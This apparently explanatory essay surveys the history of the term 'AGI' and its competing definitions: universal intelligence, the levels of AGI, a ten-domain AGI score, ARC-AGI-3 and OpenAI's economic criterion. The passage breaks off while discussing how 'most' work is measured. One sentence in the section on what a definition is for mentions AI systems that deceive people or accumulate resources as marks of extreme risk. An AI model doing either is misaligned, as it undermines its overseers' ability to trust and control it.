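# Is "AGI" a Meaningful Label? Competing Definitions and the Confusion over "15-Minute AGI"

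## Where does the term "artificial general intelligence" come from?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for an AI system with broad, roughly human-level ability. Several of the largest AI companies say they are trying to build it, but researchers have not agreed on a definition or a test. In the IBM explainer *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, Bergmann and Downie (2024) report no consensus on what would qualify. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on AI and games, calls AGI "even less well defined than AI".

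The word "general" makes sense mainly in contrast to "narrow", which researchers use for an AI system that does one kind of thing. The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but could not play draughts. A pocket calculator is an even plainer case, though few people would call it AI. It is better at arithmetic than any person but can do nothing else. Most people are mediocre at both chess and arithmetic, but they can also cook, follow an argument and learn a new card game in an evening.

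The founders of AI had this broader sort of ability in mind. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave the field its name, rested on the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. According to Bergmann and Downie, most of the progress in the following decades came in machines for single tasks, such as playing chess or diagnosing disease. In *Stronger*, a science-writing thesis at MIT, Craft (2012) still described all AI of the time as narrow, including Apple's assistant Siri and IBM's quiz champion Watson, and thought none of it came near the all-purpose intelligence of a child.

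### From a paper on war to a book title

The earliest known use of the term is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud at the University of Maryland. It warned that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI, separately or together, could set off an arms race that nuclear deterrence would not contain. By AGI, Gubrud meant systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and are "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. They did not have to resemble a brain or be conscious, but they had to be able to take over people's jobs, from running a mine to planning a battle.

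*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that retells this history, quotes Gubrud's sentence without the words "industrial or military". Without them, it reads like a definition of an all-purpose mind. The original was more specific and arguably easier to test, by checking whether a country could run its factories or fight a war without people.

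The term did not catch on until two other researchers arrived at it without having read Gubrud. AI researcher Ben Goertzel was editing a book with Cassio Pennachin on approaches to powerful, broadly capable AI, with the working title "Real AI". In the interview *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), Goertzel told Muehlhauser that he thought this title too provocative, since narrow AI is real AI too. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "artificial general intelligence". (Goertzel dates this to about 2002; Burnell and colleagues, who include Legg, say 2001.) Goertzel felt that the phrase lacked pizazz, but nobody had a better one, and the book came out under that title in 2007.

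The futurist Ray Kurzweil was already using "strong AI" for much the same thing. Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, gives two reasons for not adopting that term. The opposite of strong is weak, which seemed a needless insult to the people who had built Deep Blue. And philosophers, following John Searle's usage, already used "strong AI" for the claim that a suitably programmed computer would really have a mind, not merely behave as if it did. Another advantage of "general" was that it recalled the "g factor", the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure.

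Researchers soon rallied around the name. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a Scientific American article of September 2026, traces its early users to a group of iconoclasts who had sat out the 1990s, a low point for AI funding and confidence. Goertzel recalled that anyone who talked then of building thinking machines got a reputation as "a nutcase". He told Muehlhauser that one of his main goals was to make it easier to attract money and volunteers for his own projects, though he also wanted the wider field to grow. In 2006, he and the futurist Bruce Klein held a first workshop in Bethesda, Maryland. Goertzel found then that plenty of AI researchers hoped to build thinking machines, and some had projects, but they kept quiet for fear of what their colleagues would think. The first full conference followed in Memphis in 2008, and it became an annual event.

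Goertzel kept these conferences neutral about method. He thought earlier talk of "human-level AI" had tended to tie the goal to a particular researcher's preferred method, and he wanted to separate the two. This neutrality probably helped the term spread. It also let logicians and neuroscientists work under the same name without agreeing on what would count as success.

Large companies then took up the term. Legg and his co-founders started DeepMind in 2010 with the explicit aim of building general intelligence, and Google bought the company a few years later. OpenAI, founded in 2015, adopted the mission to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", and its 2018 charter defined AGI in terms of economically valuable work. *Learning to Play* cites a count of more than forty organisations doing active research on AGI by 2017. Researchers had once avoided the term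 for the sake of their careers, but in September 2026 OpenAI used it in a product launch, suggesting that AGI might have arrived, or nearly arrived, with its model Astra.

### How broad, and how good

The level of a system's intelligence is separate from its generality, as Musser points out with examples much like these. A calculator is superhuman but narrow. The first chatbots to run on large language models (programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to predict the next word) would attempt almost anything, but did much of it badly.

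In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) defined performance as how well a system does a given task compared with people, and generality as the range of tasks on which it reaches a target level of performance. Later papers often repeat these definitions. Deep Blue scores very high on performance and close to zero on generality. Morris and colleagues rated the chatbots of September 2023, including ChatGPT, "Competent" at short essays and simple coding, which means at least as good as the median adult who has the skill. At most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right, they rated them only "Emerging", which means about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. The overall rating was "Emerging AGI".

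The two dimensions are not fully independent, because how general a system is on this definition depends on the standard it has to meet. If it only has to make a relevant attempt at a task, the ChatGPT of 2023 was already very general, but it matched a skilled adult only at essays and simple code. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford in effect chose the lower standard when they argued in 2023 that such models already were AGI because generality is the property that counts. Morris and colleagues did not dispute what the models could do, but replied that AGI requires performance as well as generality, so a model that can write code, but not reliably correct code, does not yet qualify.

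*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and metrics, reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to the levels scheme because it sorts systems only into "narrow" and "general". They proposed five degrees of generality instead, based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied those tasks are. This seems descriptively right, but it makes "is it AGI?" harder to answer with a yes or no.

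Goertzel himself conceded that the word "general" is a problem, since no real intelligence is totally general and every system will be better at some problems than at others. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) go much further and deny that people are general at all. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best chess player in history, who is still far worse at chess than an ordinary computer program. They argue that people feel general because they cannot see what they are unable to do. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have answered that this confuses general with universal intelligence, and that a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has enough of any of these, so people can handle only a tiny fraction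 of possible problems.

That last reply looks correct, but it weakens the term less than they suppose. Most people who say "general" have meant "about as broad as a person". That human standard is usable as long as whoever applies it specifies which people and which tasks.

The more practical problem is that people have started to conflate the two dimensions in ordinary use. Agüera y Arcas complained to Musser that many people now use "AGI" to mean superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work) or a conscious machine. Under the older usage, a system with the breadth and ability of an ordinary adult would still be AGI, even though it would be neither superintelligent nor conscious.

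### Models, agents and uneven ability

Arguments about AGI often go wrong because people are unclear about what is supposed to have the ability. A model is the program that training produces. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives GPT-5 as an example and contrasts it with ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other parts. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to take a series of actions towards a goal, with little step-by-step direction from a person. It might search the web, write a program, run it, read the error message and try again. The harness, which the report calls "scaffolding", is the software around the model that gives it tools, a memory and a loop in which to act.

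Burnell and colleagues think that evaluators should test the whole system, including the harness, partly because companies often do not disclose how the parts fit together and partly because users get the whole system. They admit that the same model then counts as more intelligent in a better harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. If a system can look up historical events online, a test of its memory for history becomes a test of its ability to search. At a minimum, they recommend giving the people in the comparison group the same tools.

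Such tests are usually benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. A benchmark lets researchers compare systems with one another and, if people have also been tested, with humans. Many of the good ones are public, however, so the answers may be in a model's training data. Burnell and colleagues also found that existing benchmarks leave large gaps, including in attention, learning and social understanding.

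The last of these basic ideas is jaggedness, the unevenness of AI ability. A system may be superhuman at one task and poor at another that people find easy. The image comes from a 2023 field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, which *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) treats as its most direct evidence. In the experiment, AI substantially improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar. A small change in the wording of a request can also turn a right answer into a confident wrong one.

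Jaggedness is a problem for any one-word label. An employer who learns that a candidate can write a good legal brief may safely assume that the candidate can also keep track of a conversation. That inference is much weaker for an AI system, so a system that is "human-level" on average may not resemble any human. Burnell and colleagues propose replacing the single score with separate measurements of ten mental faculties, from perception to social cognition, each compared against a sample of adults with at least a secondary education. They expect that a system that beat the median adult on nine of the ten but fell short on the other would still struggle with at least some real work.

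### What a definition is for

People want a definition of AGI for different purposes, and a definition that works well for one may be useless for another. Morris and colleagues note that the concept is relevant to goals, predictions and risks. People also use it in contracts.

AGI can be a vague term and still serve as the name of a research goal. The Dartmouth proposal didn't define an end point either, and it launched a field. Some researchers object even to this use of the term. One 2025 paper is titled *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, and Goldfeder and colleagues would accept only a goal that is achievable in principle, internally consistent and measurable.

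AGI needs a more precise definition when it serves as a threshold. Some researchers use the term to mark the point at which extreme risks begin, such as systems that deceive people or accumulate resources. A regulator using it this way would need a criterion that applies before the danger arrives and that a developer could not easily dispute. A contract needs a date and a person with the authority to declare that AGI has been reached. The choice of definition began to have financial consequences when OpenAI and Microsoft wrote AGI into the terms of their partnership.

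Forecasts of AGI depend heavily on how the question is worded. Bergmann and Downie report an October 2023 survey in which 2,778 AI researchers gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform humans "in every possible task" by 2047. A similar survey a year earlier had given 2060. Other expert surveys have asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes as the ability to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Machines could reach that level many years before they outperform humans at every task. Newspapers can report both kinds of forecast as predictions of AGI, and readers who compare the dates will see a disagreement that may not exist.

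The levels scheme does some of these jobs better than others. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares families of AGI definitions, observes that a scheme of this kind offers a space in which to locate systems but no single threshold. That makes it useful for tracking progress, but not much help to a lawyer who needs to know whether a clause has come into force.

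In a survey of the field, Goertzel (2014) thought that full human-level AGI might be fairly simple to recognise (a robot that graduates from university would qualify), but that measures of partial progress were much more contentious. He also offered the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in a text conversation, as a simple measure of full success. By 2023 language models were passing some versions of the test, and Morris and colleagues concluded that it was not enough, so recognising full AGI has turned out to be difficult as well.

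A newer way to describe partial progress is to put a length of time before the term, as in "15-minute AGI". This sounds like a measurement but doesn't specify what the minutes count. It raises two questions: does "AGI" mean anything definite, and what does a speaker add or lose by putting a number of minutes before it?

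## What do the main definitions require?

Most definitions of AGI that are precise enough to argue about belong to four families. They define general intelligence as the ability to reach goals in many different environments, to do a wide range of tasks about as well as people, to match the mental abilities of an educated adult, or to learn new skills efficiently. Another family, based on economic value, has its own problems. A system can meet one of these definitions and fail another, mainly because they treat learning so differently.

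### Reaching goals in any environment

Shane Legg, who suggested the name AGI, also co-wrote the most mathematical of these definitions. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) collected ten definitions of human intelligence from psychologists and found much the same elements in all of them: a person, surroundings the person does not fully know, and a goal to reach there. They summarized these as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", where an agent is anything that acts, including a person.

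To turn this into mathematics, they have the agent and the environment take turns. On each turn, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, a number between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. In their example, someone tosses two coins, and a player who correctly guesses the number of heads keeps the coins. The fallen coins are the observation and the money is the reward. With fair coins, the best plan is to guess one head every time. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent player will eventually notice and change the guess. Because the reward sets the goal, nobody has to explain the game in words, so the same set-up works for a person, a dog or a program.

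The universal intelligence of an agent is then

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

- $\pi$ (pi) is the agent, written as a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives a probability for each possible next action.
- $\mu$ (mu) is one environment, a similar rule that gives probabilities for the next observation and reward.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and that never pay out more than 1 in total.
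- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of the environment in the total. Every extra bit of complexity halves it.
- $\sum$ means "add up over all the environments", and $\Upsilon$ (upsilon) is the result.

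All the weights together come to no more than 1, so the result lies between 0 and 1 as well.

Capping the total reward keeps an endless stream of rewards finite without anyone having to choose how far ahead the agent should plan. The usual method is to discount later rewards, which limits planning. If a reward loses 5% of its value with every turn of waiting, the agent has little reason to plan more than about 20 turns ahead, and whatever the rate, some tasks require planning further ahead than it encourages.

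The environments are weighted because there are infinitely many of them, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter set the weights using Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. IQ tests rely on it too. When asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. An answer of 58 gets no marks, even though there is a polynomial that fits all four numbers and gives 58 as the next one.

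In easy cases the formula ranks agents sensibly. Deep Blue earns nearly all the available reward in chess, but chess is only one environment and a fairly complex one. If the shortest program for its rules were 1,000 bits long, chess would have a weight of $2^{-1000}$, a decimal with about 300 zeros after the point. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have paid off after which observations would be hopeless at chess, but it outranks Deep Blue because it would learn simple patterns in a great many environments. AIXI, a theoretical agent that nobody could build even with unlimited money, ranks highest. It considers every environment it might be in, weights each by its simplicity, and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

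It is much less clear where a person would rank. Legg and Hutter did not know, but suspected that people might not do especially well compared with some learning algorithms, since much of the human brain is specialised for input from human senses. This is awkward for anyone who wants to define AGI and not just intelligence, because the formula has no threshold and the natural choice, a typical person's score, is unknown.

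Nobody can calculate the score exactly for any realistic agent, because nobody can compute $K$. To find the shortest program that produces a given output, one would have to try all the shorter programs. Some of those run forever, and no general method can distinguish them from slow programs that will eventually finish. A proof by contradiction shows that no cleverer method exists. Suppose someone had a program that computed $K$ for any string. A slightly longer program could then go through all strings in order and print the first one whose $K$ is over a million bits. Say this second program is 10,000 bits long. (If it is longer, one can pick a bigger number than a million.) It would then be a 10,000-bit description of a string that has no description shorter than a million bits, which is a contradiction.

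Running more of the shorter programs for longer gives an estimate of $K$ that can fall but never rise, and one never knows whether it will fall again. For this reason, *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) calls the measure "only asymptotically computable" and proposes a practical test that approximates it.

Legg and Hutter had replied to this objection in advance by saying that they were offering a definition, not a test. They compared it with how mathematicians define a random sequence, as one with no regularities, even though nobody can check for every regularity. If mathematicians had used a fixed set of checks as the definition, someone could construct a sequence that passed them all despite having an obvious pattern. This seems right, and it applies equally to AGI benchmarks. If "AGI" only means passing certain tests, a developer can reach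 it by training for those tests.

The weights are harder to defend. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects using Occam's razor to weight them. One reason to doubt the weights is that a program's length depends on the programming language. Legg and Hutter answer that changing the language changes $K$ by at most a constant, which is small for any reasonable language. But $K$ is in the exponent, so a constant of just ten bits can change an environment's weight a thousandfold. The weights also favour simple games over anything as complex as running a hospital, which would count for almost nothing. An agent near the very top of the scale would surely be impressive at complicated tasks too, but this is less obvious for agents in the middle, where actual systems would be.

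Ng (2025), in *On the Definition of Intelligence*, adds that the definition is unclear for a system such as an image generator, which has no obvious environment, goal or reward. This seems a smaller problem than the weights, since people could perhaps supply a reward by rating the images. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, value the formula's precision but object that it leaves out limited resources and the social conditions in which a real system has to work. AIXI illustrates the point about resources, because it has unlimited computing power by definition.

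### Breadth and skill compared with people

Morris and colleagues wanted something closer to what a regulator or a company could use. They reviewed nine earlier definitions and decided to count only what a system can do, so an AGI on their account does not have to think like a person or be conscious. Their scheme has six levels of performance, each with a "narrow" and a "general" version:

| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example (as rated in 2023) |
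|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | None | Calculator | Online workers doing tasks by hand |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, which corrects spelling and grammar | None |
| 4. Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
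| 5. Superhuman | Better than every person | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None; this would be superintelligence |

Morris and colleagues give a general system the highest level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, even if it does better on some. The system needs what they call metacognitive abilities, such as learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. It does not need a body, though physical skills would add to its generality. A system that could do the tasks qualifies even if nobody deploys it to do them, for example because the law forbids it.

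Autonomy has a separate scale, from a tool that a person fully controls to an agent that works alone. A very capable system makes more autonomy possible, but its owner may still use it only as a consultant. Separating the two is useful because people often use "AGI" and "autonomous AI" interchangeably.

The percentiles are stricter than they look because they refer only to adults who have the skill. A system's English has to match that of literate, fluent people, and its tax advice presumably has to match that of tax advisers. A good translator would be far below the median tax adviser at giving tax advice, and below the median surgeon at planning an operation. Hardly anyone would therefore count as "Competent" in the general column if the list were mostly professional tasks, though many people would if it were mostly everyday ones.

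So the level depends heavily on the list, and Morris and colleagues do not supply one. They also do not fix the share of tasks that a system must pass, though they expect it to be very high but below 100%, since people are inconsistent too. Fletcher and Khan regard the missing list as the scheme's central unsolved problem. The defence is that any fixed list would soon be out of date, and that a good benchmark would have to keep adding tasks. The scheme is also more usable than it seems, because ruling a system out is easier than confirming that it qualifies. To show that a system is not an AGI at some level, one only has to find tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot.

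Burnell and colleagues, who include Morris and Legg, later filled part of the gap with their ten mental faculties. They want private test questions, so that no system has seen the answers, and outside auditors to check the results. They describe one profile in which a system beats the median person on all ten faculties, and another in which it reaches the 99th percentile on all ten. They think even the second profile would need more scrutiny before anyone drew conclusions from it. Their comparison group, adults with a secondary education, also includes people who lack the skill being tested. This makes a given percentile much easier to reach on any specialised task, so the "50th percentile" is a different standard in each paper.

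*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades generality on a six-level scale instead of in two columns. The scale runs from G.0, for a system that can do nothing, to G.5, for one that can do every cognitive task that people can. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, gets G.1 because it has mastered one task. Waymo's self-driving car gets G.2 for handling a bundle of related tasks, and ChatGPT-3.5 gets G.3 because it can work in several quite different domains. G.4 requires a system to work in a majority of human cognitive domains. The paper also rates autonomy separately, and it rates Waymo's car higher than ChatGPT-3.5 on that scale.

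Morris and colleagues could accept this, since their definition of generality already allows for degrees and only their two-column table obscures that. But the G scale refers to "mastery" and to operating "successfully" without giving percentiles, so it grades breadth more finely and performance hardly at all. One could combine the two by reporting how many domains a system covers at the 50th percentile, how many at the 90th, and so on. That would be more informative than either scheme, though harder to summarize.

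### Ten abilities from intelligence testing

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as a system at least equal to a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", and lists the abilities to test. These abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which psychologists developed over about a century by giving people large sets of tests and looking for groups of tests on which the same people tended to do well. The theory places general intelligence at the top of a hierarchy, broad abilities below it, and many narrow abilities, such as remembering a short list, below those.

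The framework has ten broad domains, each worth 10% of an "AGI score":

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Judge whether a shopper knows that the crisps in a tin are mouldy | 0% | 7% |
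| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a shopping list from an earlier conversation | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Think of many uses for a pencil; avoid making up facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Copy as much text as possible in a minute | 3% | 3% |
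| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) quotes a score of 58% for GPT-5, but the current version of the paper by Hendrycks and colleagues gives 57%. Their project website gives scores for the same two models. Both models are now old, so the 57% is a 2025 result and doesn't measure current AI.

The framework consists of task descriptions with examples, not a dataset that a computer can score automatically. Anyone can try the tasks on a system and grade the answers. This makes it harder for a company to train a model specifically for the test. It also means that two graders may score the same system differently, which Hendrycks and colleagues accept.

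Only a score of 100% counts as AGI, which does not quite match the definition's standard of a well-educated adult. Many well-educated adults have forgotten calculus or never learned it, and would lose marks on history or musical judgement. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered all the domains, not simply someone with a degree. A system could therefore be at least as capable as most graduates in every domain and still not count as AGI.

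*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* criticises combining the ten scores with a simple average, which lets strength in one domain make up for total failure in another. A geometric mean, for example, multiplies the scores together and would give GPT-5 zero. Hendrycks and colleagues largely agree. They call the total a convenience, say that other weightings would be reasonable, and recommend publishing the whole profile. The weights make no difference to the definition itself, because a system reaches 100% only with full marks in every domain. They do matter for statements like "we are 57% of the way there", which are easy to draw from the score but which the method does not support.

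Tests designed for people may not measure the same things in a machine. People who do well on one kind of mental task tend to do well on others, a correlation psychologists call the g factor. This makes a short test informative about a person's other abilities. GPT-5, however, got full marks in mathematics and none for storing memories, a combination that is very rare in healthy adults. Morris and colleagues had warned that researchers should check whether human tests suit computers before using them. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) points out that AI researchers have argued about "general intelligence" with little reference to the psychological literature, where the phrase already had a definition.

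The framework avoids part of this problem by testing each narrow ability directly instead of inferring one from another. But human tests tend to leave out whatever every adult can do, because questions that everyone gets right don't help to measure differences between people, and machines may fail at some of those things. Researchers also disagree about which abilities to include. Burnell and colleagues list ten faculties too, but they treat attention, metacognition and social cognition as separate items and leave out speed, partly because it depends on hardware and network connections. Hendrycks and colleagues give speed a tenth of the marks and spread social skills over several domains.

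The score excludes motor skills and economic value, and gives almost no weight to autonomy. Planning is worth one point out of a hundred. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* observes that definitions of this type do not state whether doing each task on request is enough.

### Learning new skills efficiently

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, thought that all such lists measured the wrong thing. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system uses its starting knowledge and experience to gain skill at unfamiliar tasks. Skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce it with enough training data. If two players reach the same standard at a new board game, one after twenty games and the other after twenty million, they will score the same on a test of skill. By Chollet's definition,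 the first is far more intelligent, provided that both started with similar knowledge.

A measure of this kind has to account for a system's priors (the knowledge built into it), its experience, and how much the new task differs from those it has encountered. It also has to specify a scope of tasks, because Chollet holds that all intelligence is relative to one.

Chollet designed a test to go with the definition, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI. Each puzzle in the original version shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle is meant to be new to the solver and assumes only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea that objects hold together and can be counted, so that people and machines start from roughly the same place. A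 second version followed when systems began to make progress on the first by using enormous computing power. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on the test's competition, describes the aim of every version as "easy for humans, hard for AI".

ARC-AGI-3, released in 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games. According to *Schema* (2026), a paper that uses the test, there are 25 public games, 55 that the organisers use for their own evaluations and 55 that they keep private for the competition. Each game runs on a 64-by-64 grid and comes with no instructions, so the player has to find out by trial and error what the moves do and what counts as winning. Later levels combine the same rules in harder ways, which gives an advantage to a player who has understood the early levels.

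The score depends on how many moves the player needs. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, calculates the score for each level by dividing the number of moves in the human baseline, which comes from first-time players, by the number the AI took, then squaring the result. An AI that takes 100 moves on a level with a baseline of 10 scores 1%. *VISTA* (2026), which describes a harness for these games, adds that a system can score up to 115% on a level by beating the baseline, that later levels count for more, and that an unfinished level scores nothing. Each game's score is also capped, so fast play can make up for slow play elsewhere but not for an unfinished level. A system that finishes every level of every game in twice the human number of moves therefore scores 25%, which looks like failure in a headline.

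Legg and Hutter anticipated this sort of test. They distinguished static tests, which check what someone can already do, from dynamic tests, in which the person learns from feedback during the test. Psychologists rarely use dynamic tests because they take so much of an examiner's time, but a computer can administer them instead.

Still, the test covers only part of the definition. It counts moves but not computation, so a system can compute for hours between moves without losing marks. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the three versions, found systems with similar accuracy whose efficiency differed by a factor of more than a thousand. The score also leaves out the vast amount of training data. The games are supposed to be new, which controls for experience in one sense, but nobody knows how to measure how new a grid game is to a model trained on text about thousands of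 them.

The games may also test eyesight as much as learning. *DiG-bench* (2026) rewrote five of the public games to use short strings of text instead of grids. Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level of all five, and people lost the advantage in number of moves that they had on the originals. This evidence is only suggestive, because some of the games' logic is spatial and text could not reproduce it exactly. Still, it supports the worry in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that ARC-AGI might measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. The organisers can reply that they have already changed the format and can do so again, and that they present the test as a way of finding out what is still missing. This is reasonable, but it means that a low score is better evidence against AGI than a high score is for it.

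In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a paper written as a dialogue, a speaker named Ng doubts the definition itself. Ng accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence consists only of that. Ng imagines a language model that answers every question in some field correctly but cannot learn anything, because its internal settings can never change. Ng would still call the model intelligent within its field, and would treat efficient learning as a separate dimension.

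Legg and Hutter illustrated this old disagreement by asking whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child usually knows much less but may learn faster. They favored learning, so they are closer to Chollet than the difference in methods suggests. Defining AGI may not require choosing between knowledge and learning, because someone who says that a system can do whatever a person can do presumably means to include learning a new job.

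### An expert with no memory

A system could get full marks in nine of the ten domains that Hendrycks and colleagues define and none in long-term memory storage. It could write a legal brief, do advanced mathematics, and follow everything within a single session, but it would remember nothing after the session ended.

A system that lacked only the ability to retain new information would have an AGI score of 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues raise this case themselves and describe the result as a form of "amnesia" that would severely limit the system. A system that lacked only speed would also score 90%, but it would merely be slow. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, uses this contrast to argue against weighting all abilities equally, and questions whether a system that cannot retain new information between sessions is generally intelligent at all.

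The system could not do most jobs. After a month, a new employee knows the clients, the filing system and which mistakes to avoid, but this system would start every day as if it were the first. Its users could paste in a record of everything that had happened so far, but that is expensive, and Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that it works for tasks that build on weeks of earlier work. The system could still do jobs that come in separate pieces, like translating one document after another.

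Whether it fails Chollet's definition depends on the time span. Within a session, it might learn a new game as quickly as a person. It might even do well on ARC-AGI-3 if a whole game fits into its working memory. If the game is too long, it will forget the rules just as it reaches the later levels, which carry the most marks. Over a month, it fails more clearly, because it has to relearn each skill every time and so gains no lasting skill from a great deal of experience.

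The levels scheme doesn't settle how to classify the system. The system is at least as good as a skilled adult at most cognitive tasks, so it could be "Competent" or better. But a general system is also supposed to be able to learn new skills. Morris and colleagues ask whether some tasks, such as the metacognitive ones, should be compulsory, and leave the question unanswered. The system fails if they are compulsory, but passes easily if learning is just one task among hundreds. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, it would probably be G.4, since it covers most domains but not all.

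Universal intelligence is the least helpful definition. Legg and Hutter describe a game that rewards the agent only when it does the opposite of what it did on the previous turn. An agent that keeps no record of its last action can never learn this trivial rule. A very short program can also define a game whose reward depends on something the agent saw a million turns ago. The system would lose points in such games, and some are simple enough to have a noticeable weight, but nobody can say how many points it would lose in total.

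An engineer could change most of these results in an afternoon by giving the system a file for notes. Burnell and colleagues would test the system together with its harness, so the notes would count as memory if they worked. Hendrycks and colleagues are suspicious of such workarounds, which they call "capability contortions", because they can hide a weakness without removing it. The practical test is probably whether the system gets better at its job over several weeks with the notes, which none of the four definitions directly requires anyone to check.

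| Definition | Comparison group | Tasks | Threshold for AGI | Learning required? | Autonomy required? | Body required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence (Legg and Hutter) | None | All computable environments with a capped total reward; simpler ones weigh more | None | In effect, since the agent does not know the environment beforehand | The agent chooses every action, but the reward sets the goal | No |
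| Levels of AGI (Morris and colleagues) | Adults who have the relevant skill | A wide range of non-physical tasks, with no fixed list | Depends on the level: for "Competent", the 50th percentile on most tasks | Yes | No; it has a separate scale | No |
| AGI score (Hendrycks and colleagues) | A well-educated adult | Tests in ten equally weighted domains | 100% | Yes; storing new memories is worth 10% | Not stated | No |
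| Skill-acquisition efficiency (Chollet) | For ARC-AGI-3, people playing for the first time | Tasks that are new to the system | None in the definition; on ARC-AGI-3, matching the human baseline scores 100% | Yes; it is what the definition measures | Not stated, though ARC-AGI-3 requires exploring without instructions | No |

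## Can AGI be defined by economic value?

OpenAI avoids most of these questions about memory, puzzles and percentiles by defining AGI in terms of paid work. Its charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is attractive because employers and clients already judge whether work is good enough to pay for, so nobody has to settle what intelligence is. The definition also sensibly excludes the expert with no memory, which could not hold down most jobs.

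However, OpenAI has not kept to one wording. *The OpenAI Mission*, a post by co-founders Brockman and Sutskever, uses "automated systems" instead of "highly autonomous systems". This lowers the bar, since a dishwasher is automated but not autonomous. OpenAI's *About* page describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", without mentioning work.

A promise in OpenAI's charter depends on the exact meaning of AGI. OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", which nobody can estimate without knowing what would count as success.

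### Most of what?

Whether a system outperforms people at "most" work depends on how work is measured. Suppose a small country has 60 drivers who earn $40,000 a year, 30 accountants who earn $80,000 and 10 lawyers who earn $200,000, and they all work the same hours. Software that drives better than people would cover 60% of the hours, but only 35% of the wages and one of the three occupations. Office software that outperformed the accountants and lawyers would cover 40% of the hours, 65% of the wages and two of the three occupations. The driving software would therefore qualify as AGI if work is measured in hours, but only the office software would qualify if it is measured in wages or occupations.

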